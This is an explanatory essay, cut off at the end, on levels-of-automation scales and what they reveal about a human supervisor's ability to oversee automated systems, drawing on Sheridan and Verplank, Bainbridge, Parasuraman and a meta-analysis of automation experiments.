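# What levels-of-automation scales say about the human supervisor

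## Supervisory control and the division of work between people and machines

Levels-of-automation scales rank machines by how much of a task or decision they take over from a person. They range from a person doing everything by hand to a computer acting on its own without having to tell anyone. Engineers and regulators apply such scales to aircraft, cars, medical devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps), mostly to state whether a person keeps the power to choose an action, approve it, veto it or take the task back. A system's level indicates much less about whether that person can tell when to use that power.

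Sheridan and Verplank (1978) published the best-known of these scales, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled vehicle or arm, with sensors and motors, that lets a person work in places too deep or dangerous to enter.

When a submersible has no cable, its pictures reach the operator on the ship slowly, one frame at a time, so the screen shows where the vehicle was some moments ago. The operator turns it, sees no change, turns it further, and then finds that it has gone too far. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* describes manual control under such conditions as practically impossible without help. In simulation, Verplank tried drawing a "predictor" over the delayed picture, and people steered well with it.

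The other solution is for the operator to stop steering and instead tell a computer aboard the vehicle to hold its depth and head for a certain point. The computer makes the small corrections on board, without the delay. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace this idea to the same problem in space flight, where a signal can take minutes or hours to arrive. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested splitting the "control intelligence" between the people on the ground and the systems on the spacecraft. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes a remote manipulator they built this way. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and watched while the computer did the well-defined ones.

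### The Fitts list

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "function allocation" for assigning the parts of a task to the person or to the machine. Their usual starting point is a report on air traffic control that predates the undersea work. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), which Fitts edited and wrote with nine other psychologists, lists what people and the machines of the day each did better.

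People were rated better at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were rated better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Some of these ratings were based on measurements. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, but pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in the air took about a second and a half to begin levelling the aircraft after they were shown their instruments.

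Read literally, the Fitts list has a designer give each function to whichever party, person or machine, does it better. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a simple description of how designers actually automate, but concede that machines had by then begun to perform several of the functions listed as human strengths, including inductive reasoning. They also report that Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

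In 1963 the researcher Nehemiah Jordan objected to scoring people and machines against one another on a common list, because they complement each other and the comparison misses how they work together. The person also tends to lose the comparison, because once someone can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's, an engineer can in principle build a machine to perform it. Taken to its conclusion, this approach means automating whatever a machine can do and leaving people the rest. Hawley and colleagues point out that the rest may be too much work, too little, or a set of odd jobs from which nobody could form a clear picture of the process.

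The list leaves out supervision. Every entry is about doing a task rather than watching something else do it, although automating a task usually creates the job of watching. Elsewhere in their report, Fitts and his co-authors were pessimistic about people in that job, because people become bored and inattentive when little happens. They also argued that even if equipment forced a controller's attention to a failure, the controller could not decide intelligently without already knowing the traffic picture at that moment and just before it. They recommended that machines monitor people instead, much as railways had given staff the work of keeping trains moving and left preventing collisions mainly to automatic equipment. Their view was partly informed opinion. They acknowledged that people did monitor electrical substations, and they offered their claim as a hypothesis for others to test.

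### What a supervisor does

Computers shifted the division of work toward the machine controlling and the person watching. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine that does the direct work, watches it and at times overrides it. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes two computers between the person and the job. One is with the operator and helps with planning, programming and diagnosis. The other is at the work site and runs the fast loop of sensing and acting. He compares the operator to someone supervising a human subordinate.

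Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five tasks. Imagine a plant that makes resin in batches, in a heated reactor under computer control.

- Plan: before the shift, the operator decides to run tonight's batch slowly, because the raw material comes from a new supplier.
- Teach: she enters the temperatures that the reactor should reach hour by hour, and the limits at which the computer should cut the heat.
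- Monitor: she watches the actual temperature against the target, and divides her attention between that display and the others.
- Intervene: a cooling valve sticks, so she gives the computer new instructions or works the valve herself.
- Learn: she finds that the new material heats faster than the old one, and uses this to predict how the next batch will behave.

The tasks form loops of different lengths. Monitoring mostly leads to more monitoring. After intervening, the operator returns to teaching because the computer needs a new target, and she uses what she learns from one batch to plan the next. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions instead of five, making diagnosis a separate task between monitoring and intervening. This is a good addition because seeing that a temperature is wrong and working out why take different knowledge, and an operator may be able to do one without the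 other.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the operator's job harder, even though supervising a plant seems easier than working its valves by hand all night. Her paper mostly concerns process plants.

She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever he cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails (or calling somebody who can).

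Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching screens may perform like a novice when he takes over. If the output then starts to swing, he will struggle to tell whether the plant or his own control is at fault. He also needs more skill than usual, because he is taking over after something has already gone wrong.

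Knowledge also decays, since people recall most easily what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching without practice does little. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never have the chance to acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act quickly on an alarm has no time to do this.

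Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can monitor a source of information for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The last step in Bainbridge's argument is that even an operator who never got bored would have "an impossible task", because the problem is one of knowledge more than attention. A company installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge, at some more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated because human judgment was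 not good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

"Impossible" seems too strong as a general verdict. It applies when the only way to check a decision is to make it again, but the resin operator can often just check whether the temperature is within its limits. Bainbridge herself discusses displays that show target values, and she thought it sensible to wire the main instruments directly so that operators would not depend on the computer for all their information. Even so, an automatic controller can mask a developing fault by correcting for it, so that the readings look normal until the process can no longer be controlled.

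She recommended that operators control the process by hand for part of every shift and practice on simulators, and that shutdown be automatic wherever that is simple and cheap. She also thought that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. These measures cost money, and plants where operators rarely have to step in may need to spend the most on training them.

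The experiments she reviewed had mixed results. In one pair of results, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, which was more complex. In another study, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their work. So the ironies are reasons to doubt the human backup, but they don't establish that an automated system performs worse than a manual one. De Winter and Dodou point out that some of the ironies were not new, since the 1951 report had already described pilots who lose their manual skill by relying on the autopilot.

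### Authority, ability and responsibility

Saying that "the human is in charge" of such a system conflates authority, ability and responsibility. Authority is the power to decide, for instance to stop a batch. Ability is the knowledge, current information, skill and time a person needs to decide well. Responsibility means having to answer for the result.

Suppose the resin operator has a stop button, her name on the batch record, and a year of uneventful shifts behind her. She has full authority and full responsibility, but her ability to intervene may have declined for lack of practice. A maintenance technician who can hear the cooling pump failing may be in the opposite position, with a good idea of what is wrong but no power to stop anything. Bainbridge described the monitor's job as very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility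 requires.

Fitts and his co-authors wanted to keep authority and ability together, so they proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide. Pilots should make immediate flying decisions because they know their fuel and whether ice is forming, while ground controllers should plan the flow of traffic because they can track it over a wide area. This rule is harder to apply to supervisory control, where the computer often has the most recent information but the person has the authority to overrule it.

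The American Patriot air-defence system shows what can go wrong. According to Hawley and colleagues, Patriot units in both Gulf wars successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. The system also misclassified some of the objects it tracked, which led to an unacceptable number of engagements against friendly forces. An operator's power to hold fire does not protect a friendly aircraft if the screen labels it as a missile and the operator has no other information.

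Responsibility can also weaken when a machine shares the work. Sheridan lists its "diffusion and abandonment" among the ways automation alienates people from what they do. A level of automation mainly describes authority rather than responsibility.

Researchers have specific terms for the state of the human supervisor. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Complacency is monitoring or checking automation less than its possible failures require. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the available evidence supports. An operator who stops looking at the reactor temperature because the controller has never failed is complacent, and her situation awareness will suffer. She shows automation bias if she does look, sees a separately wired gauge reading high and, with no good reason to doubt it, still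 accepts the computer's report that all is well.

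## The ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank

The scale was a small part of the 1978 report. Sheridan and Verplank also covered the tasks that undersea vehicles perform, the hardware and programming languages used to control them, and what researchers then knew about how well people operate a remote arm. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale didn't tell designers how to use it, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended it to.

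Many later writers use a shorter version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, reprints it in a paper on aviation, and Cummings reprints it with small changes of wording in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014). The second column below gives the short version, lightly trimmed. The other columns show what each entry implies for a single decision.

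| Level | Short version (2000) | Who generates the options | Who selects | Who must act for execution to happen | Who learns of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer offers no assistance; human must take all decisions and actions | Person | Person | Person | Person, who did it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | Computer | Person | Person | Person, before |
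| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few | Computer | Person, from the few | Person | Person, before |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Computer | Computer proposes, person decides | Person | Person, before |
| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the human approves | Computer | Computer, if the person agrees | Person, by approving | Person, before |
| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | Computer | Computer, unless the person objects | Nobody | Person, before |
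| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Person, after |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Person, after, on request |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Person, after, if the computer's rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody |

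Some of these cells require interpretation because the entries depend on one another. "That suggestion" at level 5 is the one from level 4, and the level 7 entry doesn't specify who chose what the computer executes. In a variant printed by SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, the computer explicitly "chooses a method" at levels 7 and 8 and then executes it.

### One valve at ten levels

At ten past two in the morning, the main thermometer on the resin plant's reactor reads six degrees above target. A steam line heats the reactor, so shutting the steam valve would stop the overheating, but it would probably ruin the batch. The operator could also halve the steam, open the cooling valve further, or wait a minute and compare a second gauge. The thermometer may be wrong, in which case shutting the valve would waste a good batch.

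At level 1 she notices the reading and thinks of the options herself, then turns the valve by hand. At level 2 the computer lists all four options on a screen, and she picks one and carries it out. At level 3 the computer lists only two, shutting the valve or halving the steam. She may still think of waiting for the second gauge, but the screen won't show it. At level 4 the screen shows only "shut the steam valve", and she either does that or does something else.

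Level 5 adds a button that the supervisor must press before the computer shuts the valve. Level 6 replaces the button with a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, after which the computer shuts the valve unless she cancels. The screen is almost the same at both levels, but if she is out of the room, the steam keeps flowing at level 5 and the valve shuts at level 6.

At level 7 the valve shuts at once and the operator gets a message. At level 8 it also shuts at once, but she finds out only if she queries the computer. At level 9 she gets a message only if the software classes the event as worth reporting. The scale's wording is that the computer "decides to" inform her, but in an ordinary control system an engineer chose the threshold long before that night. The engineer therefore has considerable influence over what she knows, but the scale doesn't account for him. At level 10 the system has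 no provision for informing her, and she may not find out until someone cleans out the reactor in the morning.

From level 7 upward, the valve shuts at the same moment and for the same reason, and whether that was a mistake depends on the thermometer. These levels differ only in what the operator is told about it.

### Options, permission and information

So the scale varies different things at different points. Levels 2 to 4 vary how many options the person sees, 5 and 6 vary whose permission the action needs, and 7 to 9 vary what the person learns afterwards. A designer could set these separately. Suppose each had four settings:

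- options shown: none, all, a few, or one;
- permission: the person does the job herself, the computer waits for approval, the computer waits for a veto, or it waits for nobody;
- report afterwards: always, on request, by the computer's own rule, or never.

That gives 64 combinations. Some are silly, such as asking for approval of an action without showing what it is, but many are sensible designs, and the scale has only ten entries. It follows a single path through the combinations, along which the computer first offers fewer options, then no longer needs permission, and then no longer reports what it did.

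Many real designs would not follow that route. The plant's computer could show all four options, mark shutting the valve as its preference, and shut it after thirty seconds unless she picks another. This design would be at level 2 for the options it shows but level 6 for how it handles permission. A writer on the trade site SmartData Collective similarly complained that the scale ties the number of options too closely to how far the computer acts by itself.

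Versions of the scale differ even on how the computer handles the options. At level 3 in the 2000 list, the computer narrows the alternatives down, while in SKYbrary's wording it "prioritizes" them. If "wait for the second gauge" is ranked last of four options, the operator can still find it, but if the computer has removed it, she has to remember that it exists. A ranked list of forty may leave her no better off than a short list, because she won't get past the first few in time. Her chance of spotting a better option depends on these details, but both designs could be labelled "level 3".

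The same SmartData Collective piece points to a gap at the bottom of the scale. A system can present the information a person needs without listing any decisions. At the resin plant, this might be a display that plots both temperature gauges side by side over the last hour. It offers no alternatives, so it doesn't reach level 2, but it is more than the "no assistance" of level 1. It is also the most likely way for the operator to notice that one gauge has drifted. A scale based on who decides captures little about such a display, because the display helps her judge without taking over any part of the decision.

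One can defend the order of the levels because each step along this route takes something away from the person. From level 8 to level 9, she loses the power to get an answer by asking, but she may not end up knowing less. At level 8 she has to suspect that something happened before she will ask, so an operator who is busy with another reactor may learn more at level 9, provided that the computer's rule flags the right events. If the thermometer has failed in a way that the computer cannot detect, the rule may flag nothing, and being able to ask is then more useful. Which level leaves her better informed depends on the fault and on how attentive she is, so we cannot tell from the level numbers alone.

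The steps between levels are not equal in size. Going from level 4 to 5 mostly changes whether the person or the computer moves the valve, while going from 5 to 6 changes what happens when nobody responds. The levels are ranks, so it makes no sense to average them or to call level 8 twice as automated as level 4.

The scale also doesn't measure how much work a single decision covers. Approving a valve closure that takes a few seconds and approving a program that runs the reactor until morning are both level 5. Pilots seem to care about this difference. MITRE mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot with flight guidance for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours. The second and third differ largely in how long the crew leaves the automation running.

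A level describes a single decision better than it describes a whole machine. Cummings gives the example of the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009. The captain himself chose to ditch rather than try for a nearby airport. But after a complete engine failure, Cummings writes, the control system of that aircraft, an Airbus A320, automatically trims the plane, computes the best glide speed and adjusts the pitch for landing, which pilots find hard to maintain. Choosing where to land was at or near level 1, and trimming was at level 7 or above. A single level for the aircraft would not show this division of work, which Cummings considers critical to the outcome. Parasuraman and his colleagues addressed part of this problem by applying the levels separately to four stages of work, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

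Cummings writes that the scale addresses who has the authority to make the final decision and, to a much smaller degree, how the person and the computer work together. That seems right, but the scale was still useful. Engineers with little training in human factors wanted a way to think about sharing work with an operator, and Cummings credits the levels with giving them a picture of the possible designs and a vocabulary for debating them.

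### What the short list dropped

In the 1978 version, as later authors usually quote it, the person does the whole job at level 1 up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement. At level 2 the computer helps by determining the options, and at level 3 it also suggests one, which the person need not follow. At level 4 the computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out, and at level 5 it carries the action out if the person approves. At level 6 it informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. It always tells the person what it did at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only when it decides that the person should know at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

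Some of the differences reflect the undersea setting. A person on a ship cannot turn a bolt on the seabed, so even the lowest level of the 1978 list needed a machine to do the physical work. The short list dropped that assumption, which made it easier to apply to other kinds of work. It also added a separate level at which the computer narrows the options to a few. At the top level, the computer in the 1978 list might still tell the person what it had done, but in the short list it ignores the person.

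The layout changed more. The original table had separate columns for human functions and computer functions, joined by arrows. In that form, the valve at level 5 would have "finds the options", "selects one" and "shuts the valve" in the computer's column and "approves" in the person's, with one arrow to the person for the proposal and another back to the computer for the approval. The short list reduces all of this to one phrase about what the computer does.

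Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich (2017), in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools*, observed that the short list makes human activity explicit only at levels 1, 5 and 6. In its wording, the human takes the decisions and actions at level 1, approves at level 5, and may veto at level 6. Level 8 implies that somebody asks a question, but the other levels mention the human, if at all, as someone the computer informs or ignores.

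The operator still has work to do at those levels. At levels 2 to 4 she must read the options, judge them against whatever else she knows, and carry one out. At level 7 she learns that the valve has shut. She must then work out whether the computer was right and, if it wasn't, reopen the valve before the batch cools too far. This may be the hardest job of the night, but the phrase "informs the human" gives a designer no reason to plan for it. With two columns, the designer would at least see an empty cell on the human side, though he might fill it badly and leave out a task such as "compares the two gauges".

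An eight-level revision on PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page for oil and gas engineers, describes the human's part in a little more detail than the ten-level short version does. At its level 2 the human asks the computer for options and selects from them, while at level 3 the computer suggests options to the human. An operator who asks for options has already noticed that something needs a decision, while one who receives them unasked may first see the problem through the computer's list. The ten-level short version omits this distinction, since at its level 2 the computer simply "offers" the alternatives. PetroWiki's version is less detailed at the higher levels, with one level for a computer that acts and then informs the human, and a final level of full autonomy for everything beyond that.

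### How much time at level 6

The most important difference in wording may be at level 6. In the 1978 entry, as usually quoted, the person has plenty of time to stop the action. In the 2000 list, the person has "a restricted time to veto", and in PetroWiki's list the computer acts "unless human disapproves", with no time stated.

Suppose the operator needs forty seconds to walk to the second gauge and read it, and about four minutes to get a technician to look at the thermometer. A ten-second countdown satisfies the 2000 wording, because ten seconds is a restricted time. It does not satisfy the older wording on any reasonable reading, because she cannot find out in ten seconds whether to stop the valve. To claim that she has "plenty of time", as the older wording requires, a designer would have to know how long the check takes. The older wording therefore concerns, if only vaguely, the supervisor's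 ability, while the newer wording concerns only her authority. A system can meet the newer wording even if nobody could ever use the veto well.

This argument relies heavily on a few words. The older phrase circulates largely through quotation, and the several versions of the scale show how freely people reword it. Parasuraman and his co-authors may have shortened the entry without meaning to lower a requirement. "Plenty" is also vague, because it doesn't specify how much time is enough, or for whom. Every veto window is restricted in the sense that it must end before the action can happen. Still, an engineer who works from the short list isn't prompted to ask how long checking takes.

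### When the alternatives are hard to find

The scale is harder to apply to a system that offers one option and makes the others laborious to reach. Suppose the screen shows "shut the steam valve" above an approval button. The three alternatives are available, but the operator needs 15 seconds to reach them through a series of menus. The computer then takes 20 seconds to predict each one's effect on the temperature, and she needs another 30 seconds to compare the results. Considering the alternatives therefore takes 105 seconds, but if the reading is correct, the batch will be beyond saving in 90.

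The system looks like level 2 if we judge it by what the operator is allowed to do, since the computer can supply a complete set of alternatives and she may choose any of them. If we judge it by what the screen shows her, it is level 5, with one suggestion awaiting approval. The plant's owner could cite the level 2 description to argue that she has a free choice, and nothing in the scale's wording would clearly refute him. A stricter rule might count only the options she can find and compare before the deadline. This would put the system at level 5, but it requires timing her at work, and the scale includes no such measurement.

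Settling on level 5 doesn't help much either. A better screen could show the same suggestion and button along with the alternatives and their predicted temperatures, and it would still be level 5. In both designs the operator must approve the action and can refuse it. But with the first screen, refusing mostly means letting the temperature climb while she looks for something else to do.

The alternatives buried in the menus matter most when the operator has information that the computer lacks. Cummings notes that optimisation software can only weigh the quantifiable variables that its designers identified in advance, so a route planner may have no information about an accident on the road. At the resin plant, the operator may know that a technician replaced the thermometer at midnight and had trouble calibrating it. Waiting for the second gauge would then be the best option, but she would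 have to go through three menus to find it.

Cummings also offers some support for the simple screen, however, arguing that under time pressure people often do better with a quick solution that is good enough than with a slower search for the best one. If the thermometer is right, an operator who presses the button at once does well, while one who spends 105 seconds exploring alternatives loses her chance to act in time. But pressing the button at once ruins the batch if the thermometer is wrong.

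## Stages and degrees of automation, and whether they predict performance

Before a supervisor has an action to approve, a machine has often already taken measurements, discarded some and interpreted the rest. If it made a mistake in any of these steps, her power to refuse the action helps only if she can discover the mistake. The ten levels cover little of this earlier work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which printed the short version of the levels, also proposed a way to describe it.

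### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, action selection, and action implementation. Information acquisition means collecting and filtering data, and information analysis means working out what the data show, as in a diagnosis or a forecast. The stages roughly follow the order in which a person would do the task unaided. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels.

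The ten-level list fits the selection stage best. It has to be adapted somewhat for acquisition and analysis, where there isn't yet an action to approve. For acquisition, software that highlights unusual readings but leaves the others on the screen would be at a low level of automation, and software that discards readings before anyone sees them would be at a high level.

As an example, imagine a system that controls the insulin of a patient in intensive care.

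| Stage | What the system does | Level | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and software discards readings that it classes as noise | High | Test a drop of blood by hand; she cannot see the discarded readings |
| Information analysis | Software forecasts glucose for the next half-hour and sounds an alarm if the forecast is too low | Medium | Compare the forecast with a graph of the readings that the software kept |
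| Action selection | Software suggests one insulin rate and waits for approval | Medium (level 5 of the ten) | Approve it or enter another rate |
| Action implementation | A pump delivers the approved rate | High | Stop the pump |

Suppose the patient rolls over onto the sensor, and the pressure makes it read too low. The software then forecasts a dangerous drop in glucose and suggests stopping the insulin. If the nurse approves, the patient's glucose will rise unnecessarily.

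The nurse is free to refuse the suggestion, but whether she has a reason to depends on the first two rows of the table. If the graph shows glucose falling sharply just after the patient moved, she may suspect the sensor and test a drop of blood. If the software has smoothed the fall into a gradual decline, the suggestion will look sensible. The ten-level scale puts this system at level 5 in both cases, so the four-part profile is an improvement. It is still coarse, because "high" acquisition indicates that software filters the readings, but not whether the nurse can retrieve what it filtered out.

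The level of automation at one stage is largely independent of the level at another. A hospital could let a computer make the diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to a doctor, or it could have the doctor make the diagnosis and let a computer choose the treatment for it.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a tool for deciding what to automate and how far. Their primary criteria are the effects on the person's performance, namely mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. If the insulin system set its own rates, for instance, the nurse would no longer have to set them repeatedly all night, but she would get less practice at it and might look at the graph less often. The designer would also have to consider how often the sensor misreads and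 that too much insulin can kill.

The model doesn't assign weights to these criteria. Suppose automatic rate-setting lowers both the nurse's workload and her situation awareness. The designer then needs to know roughly how large each effect is, which has to come from experiments because the model can't supply it.

### Endsley and Kaber's four functions

The human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and David Kaber had divided the work differently a year earlier, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Their four functions are monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. A designer can give each function to the person, the computer or both, which allows 81 allocations. Endsley and Kaber drew a series of levels from these.

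Endsley and Kaber's scheme divides decisions more finely than the four-stage model does, and information more coarsely. It would put the insulin software's filter and its forecast together under monitoring, although they can go wrong in quite different ways. But it separates listing the options from picking one. The four-stage model puts both under action selection, so a nurse who chooses from the computer's list and one who thinks up her own options differ only in level of automation.

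Endsley and Kaber tested their levels of automation on thirty people performing a simulated control task under changing conditions. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, as it did several times, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This is a problem for designs that try to keep a person involved by having her add her own ideas to the computer's. The reason may be similar to that in a case Bainbridge reviewed, where a computer aid gave operators more to check but still left them to make the decision.

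In this task, letting the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. People may have used the time this saved to keep watch, though those with other work to do might well have used it for that work instead.

### Ranking systems by degree of automation

A single experiment with thirty people can't settle much, and in other studies researchers had automated different tasks at different stages. To combine the studies in a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues needed to rank very different systems from less to more automated. They called this ranking the degree of automation.

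Under their rules, all else being equal, a higher level at the same stage counts as more automation, and so does a later stage at the same level. A system with both higher levels and more automated stages therefore also has more automation. Counting a later stage as more makes sense because systems in the experiments that automated a later stage usually automated the earlier ones too. For example, software that recommends a treatment has normally analysed the symptoms first.

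The rules are easiest to see for systems that differ at one stage each. Write a system as a pair (*s*, *l*), where *s* is the stage, from 1 to 4, and *l* is the level. System B then has a higher degree of automation than system A if

*s*(B) ≥ *s*(A) and *l*(B) ≥ *l*(A), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

Take four pieces of medical software:

- (2, low) lists several possible diagnoses.
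- (2, high) settles on one diagnosis.
- (3, low) lists several possible treatments.
- (3, high) settles on one treatment.

The program that lists diagnoses has the lowest degree of automation, and the one that settles on a treatment has the highest. But the rules do not rank the program that settles on one diagnosis against the program that lists treatments, because the first is at a higher level and the second is at a later stage. To compare them, we would need to know how much a higher level counts relative to a later stage, which requires a scale on which the distances between levels mean something. Onnasch and her colleagues had no confidence that anyone had built such a scale or could.

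This wasn't a problem for their analysis, because none of their experiments made such a comparison, but a hospital might have to make one. If the program settles on one diagnosis, a doctor can choose any treatment, but the patient may not have that disease. If the program lists treatments instead, she has made the diagnosis herself and knows which symptoms didn't fit, but the best treatment may be missing from the list. The two designs can lead her to make different mistakes, and the degree of automation doesn't help the hospital choose between the designs.

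### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Onnasch and her colleagues found 18 experiments since 1990 that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, giving manual control a rank of 0. They also ranked the conditions by result, treating two as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

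Next they computed Kendall's tau for each experiment, a correlation between two rankings. It compares the conditions in pairs. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation also had the higher result, and disagrees if it had the lower one. When several conditions tie on the result but none tie on automation, the formula is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*))

where *C* is the number of pairs that agree, *D* the number that disagree, *N* the number of all pairs and *T* the number that tie. Suppose an experiment had three degrees of automation, and people performed best with the highest while the other two didn't differ significantly. There are three pairs, of which two agree and one ties, so τ = 2/√6, or about .82. Several of the experiments have exactly this value.

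Tau measures how consistently the result rises or falls with automation, not the size of the change. The value would be .82 whether the best condition saved people one second or ten minutes, as long as the difference was significant. The researchers averaged the values across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the expected direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
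|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task, automation working | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance on the same task after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 |
| Performance on other tasks, automation working | 8 | +.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse after it failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The result undermines the idea that a medium level of automation is a safe compromise. Each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance at some risk of a worse takeover, and Onnasch and her colleagues found no level below which the improvement came without that risk.

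The evidence for the gain in routine performance is stronger than the evidence for the drawbacks. Only one of the 16 experiments on routine performance found the opposite. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five showed a loss, four showed no effect and two showed an improvement, and the average effect was only just statistically significant (p = .049). The effect on workload fell just short of significance (p = .056).

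Endsley and Kaber's experiment was one of the two that showed an improvement, with a correlation of +.60. Its correlation for workload was +.80, which means that people felt busier as the degree of automation rose. Yet Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected the options. Both results can be true if automating some other function added work, but a designer who saw only the single ranking would miss that difference between functions.

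In six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated selection of actions, the average correlation was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the machine starts to choose for them. Their explanation is that people stay aware of a situation by working out what to do about it. They advised giving people some part in both selecting and implementing actions wherever a takeover could matter. Their conclusion fits only loosely with the 1999 experiment, in which recovery depended on implementation.

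Going by the values for the individual experiments, the −.90 rests on only two of the six, because the others didn't measure performance after a breakdown. The two correlations were −1 and −.82. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, one of her co-authors on the meta-analysis, helped to run both experiments. These two also account for a good part of the overall −.34, since the other seven average only about −.17. There may well be a critical boundary between analysis and selection, but this is weak evidence for it.

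Even a solid correlation would not be enough for a designer to decide what to build. Suppose that a higher degree of automation brings a gain *g* each time it works and an extra loss *c* each time it fails, and that it fails with probability *p*. It is worth having on average if (1 − *p*)*g* > *pc*, or equivalently if *p* < *g*/(*g* + *c*). If the loss from one failure equals 200 routine gains, the automation has to fail less than about once in 200 uses. Rank correlations don't measure *g* or *c*, so they support the claim that there is a trade-off but don't show whether it is a good one for any given system.

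### Breakdowns and wrong advice

For the −.34 and −.90 figures, "failure" meant only a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the whole task by hand.

For the nurse, this would be like the insulin software shutting down. She gets no suggestion and knows she has to set the rate herself, though she may do it badly if she is out of practice. But when the patient rolls onto the sensor, the software keeps running and makes a plausible but wrong suggestion. She then needs some way to tell that this suggestion differs from the last fifty. A nurse could be excellent at setting rates by hand and still approve it. We can therefore learn from the breakdown results how well she would take over, but very little about how well she would tell wrong suggestions from right ones.

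The meta-analysis covers wrong advice under situation awareness. Onnasch and her colleagues counted commission errors there, as signs that people had not realised the automation was mistaken. They also included omission errors, confusion about which mode a machine was in, scores on tests of what people knew about the situation, and people's ratings of their own awareness. Where an experiment had several such measures, they merged them into one ranking. Readers therefore can't tell from the −.29 how often people followed bad advice, and would have to read the experiments that measured this directly one by one.

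Commission errors also may not belong under situation awareness. A nurse might see the sharp drop in the graph, suspect the sensor, and approve the suggestion anyway because the system has been right all week or because her hospital expects nurses to follow it. Poor situation awareness would not have caused her mistake, and a better display might not prevent it.

### Does the effect hold for professionals?

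The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, made this their main objection in 2018. They argued that the results might be valid for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of power plants should not rely on them. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they examined the other four experiments separately.

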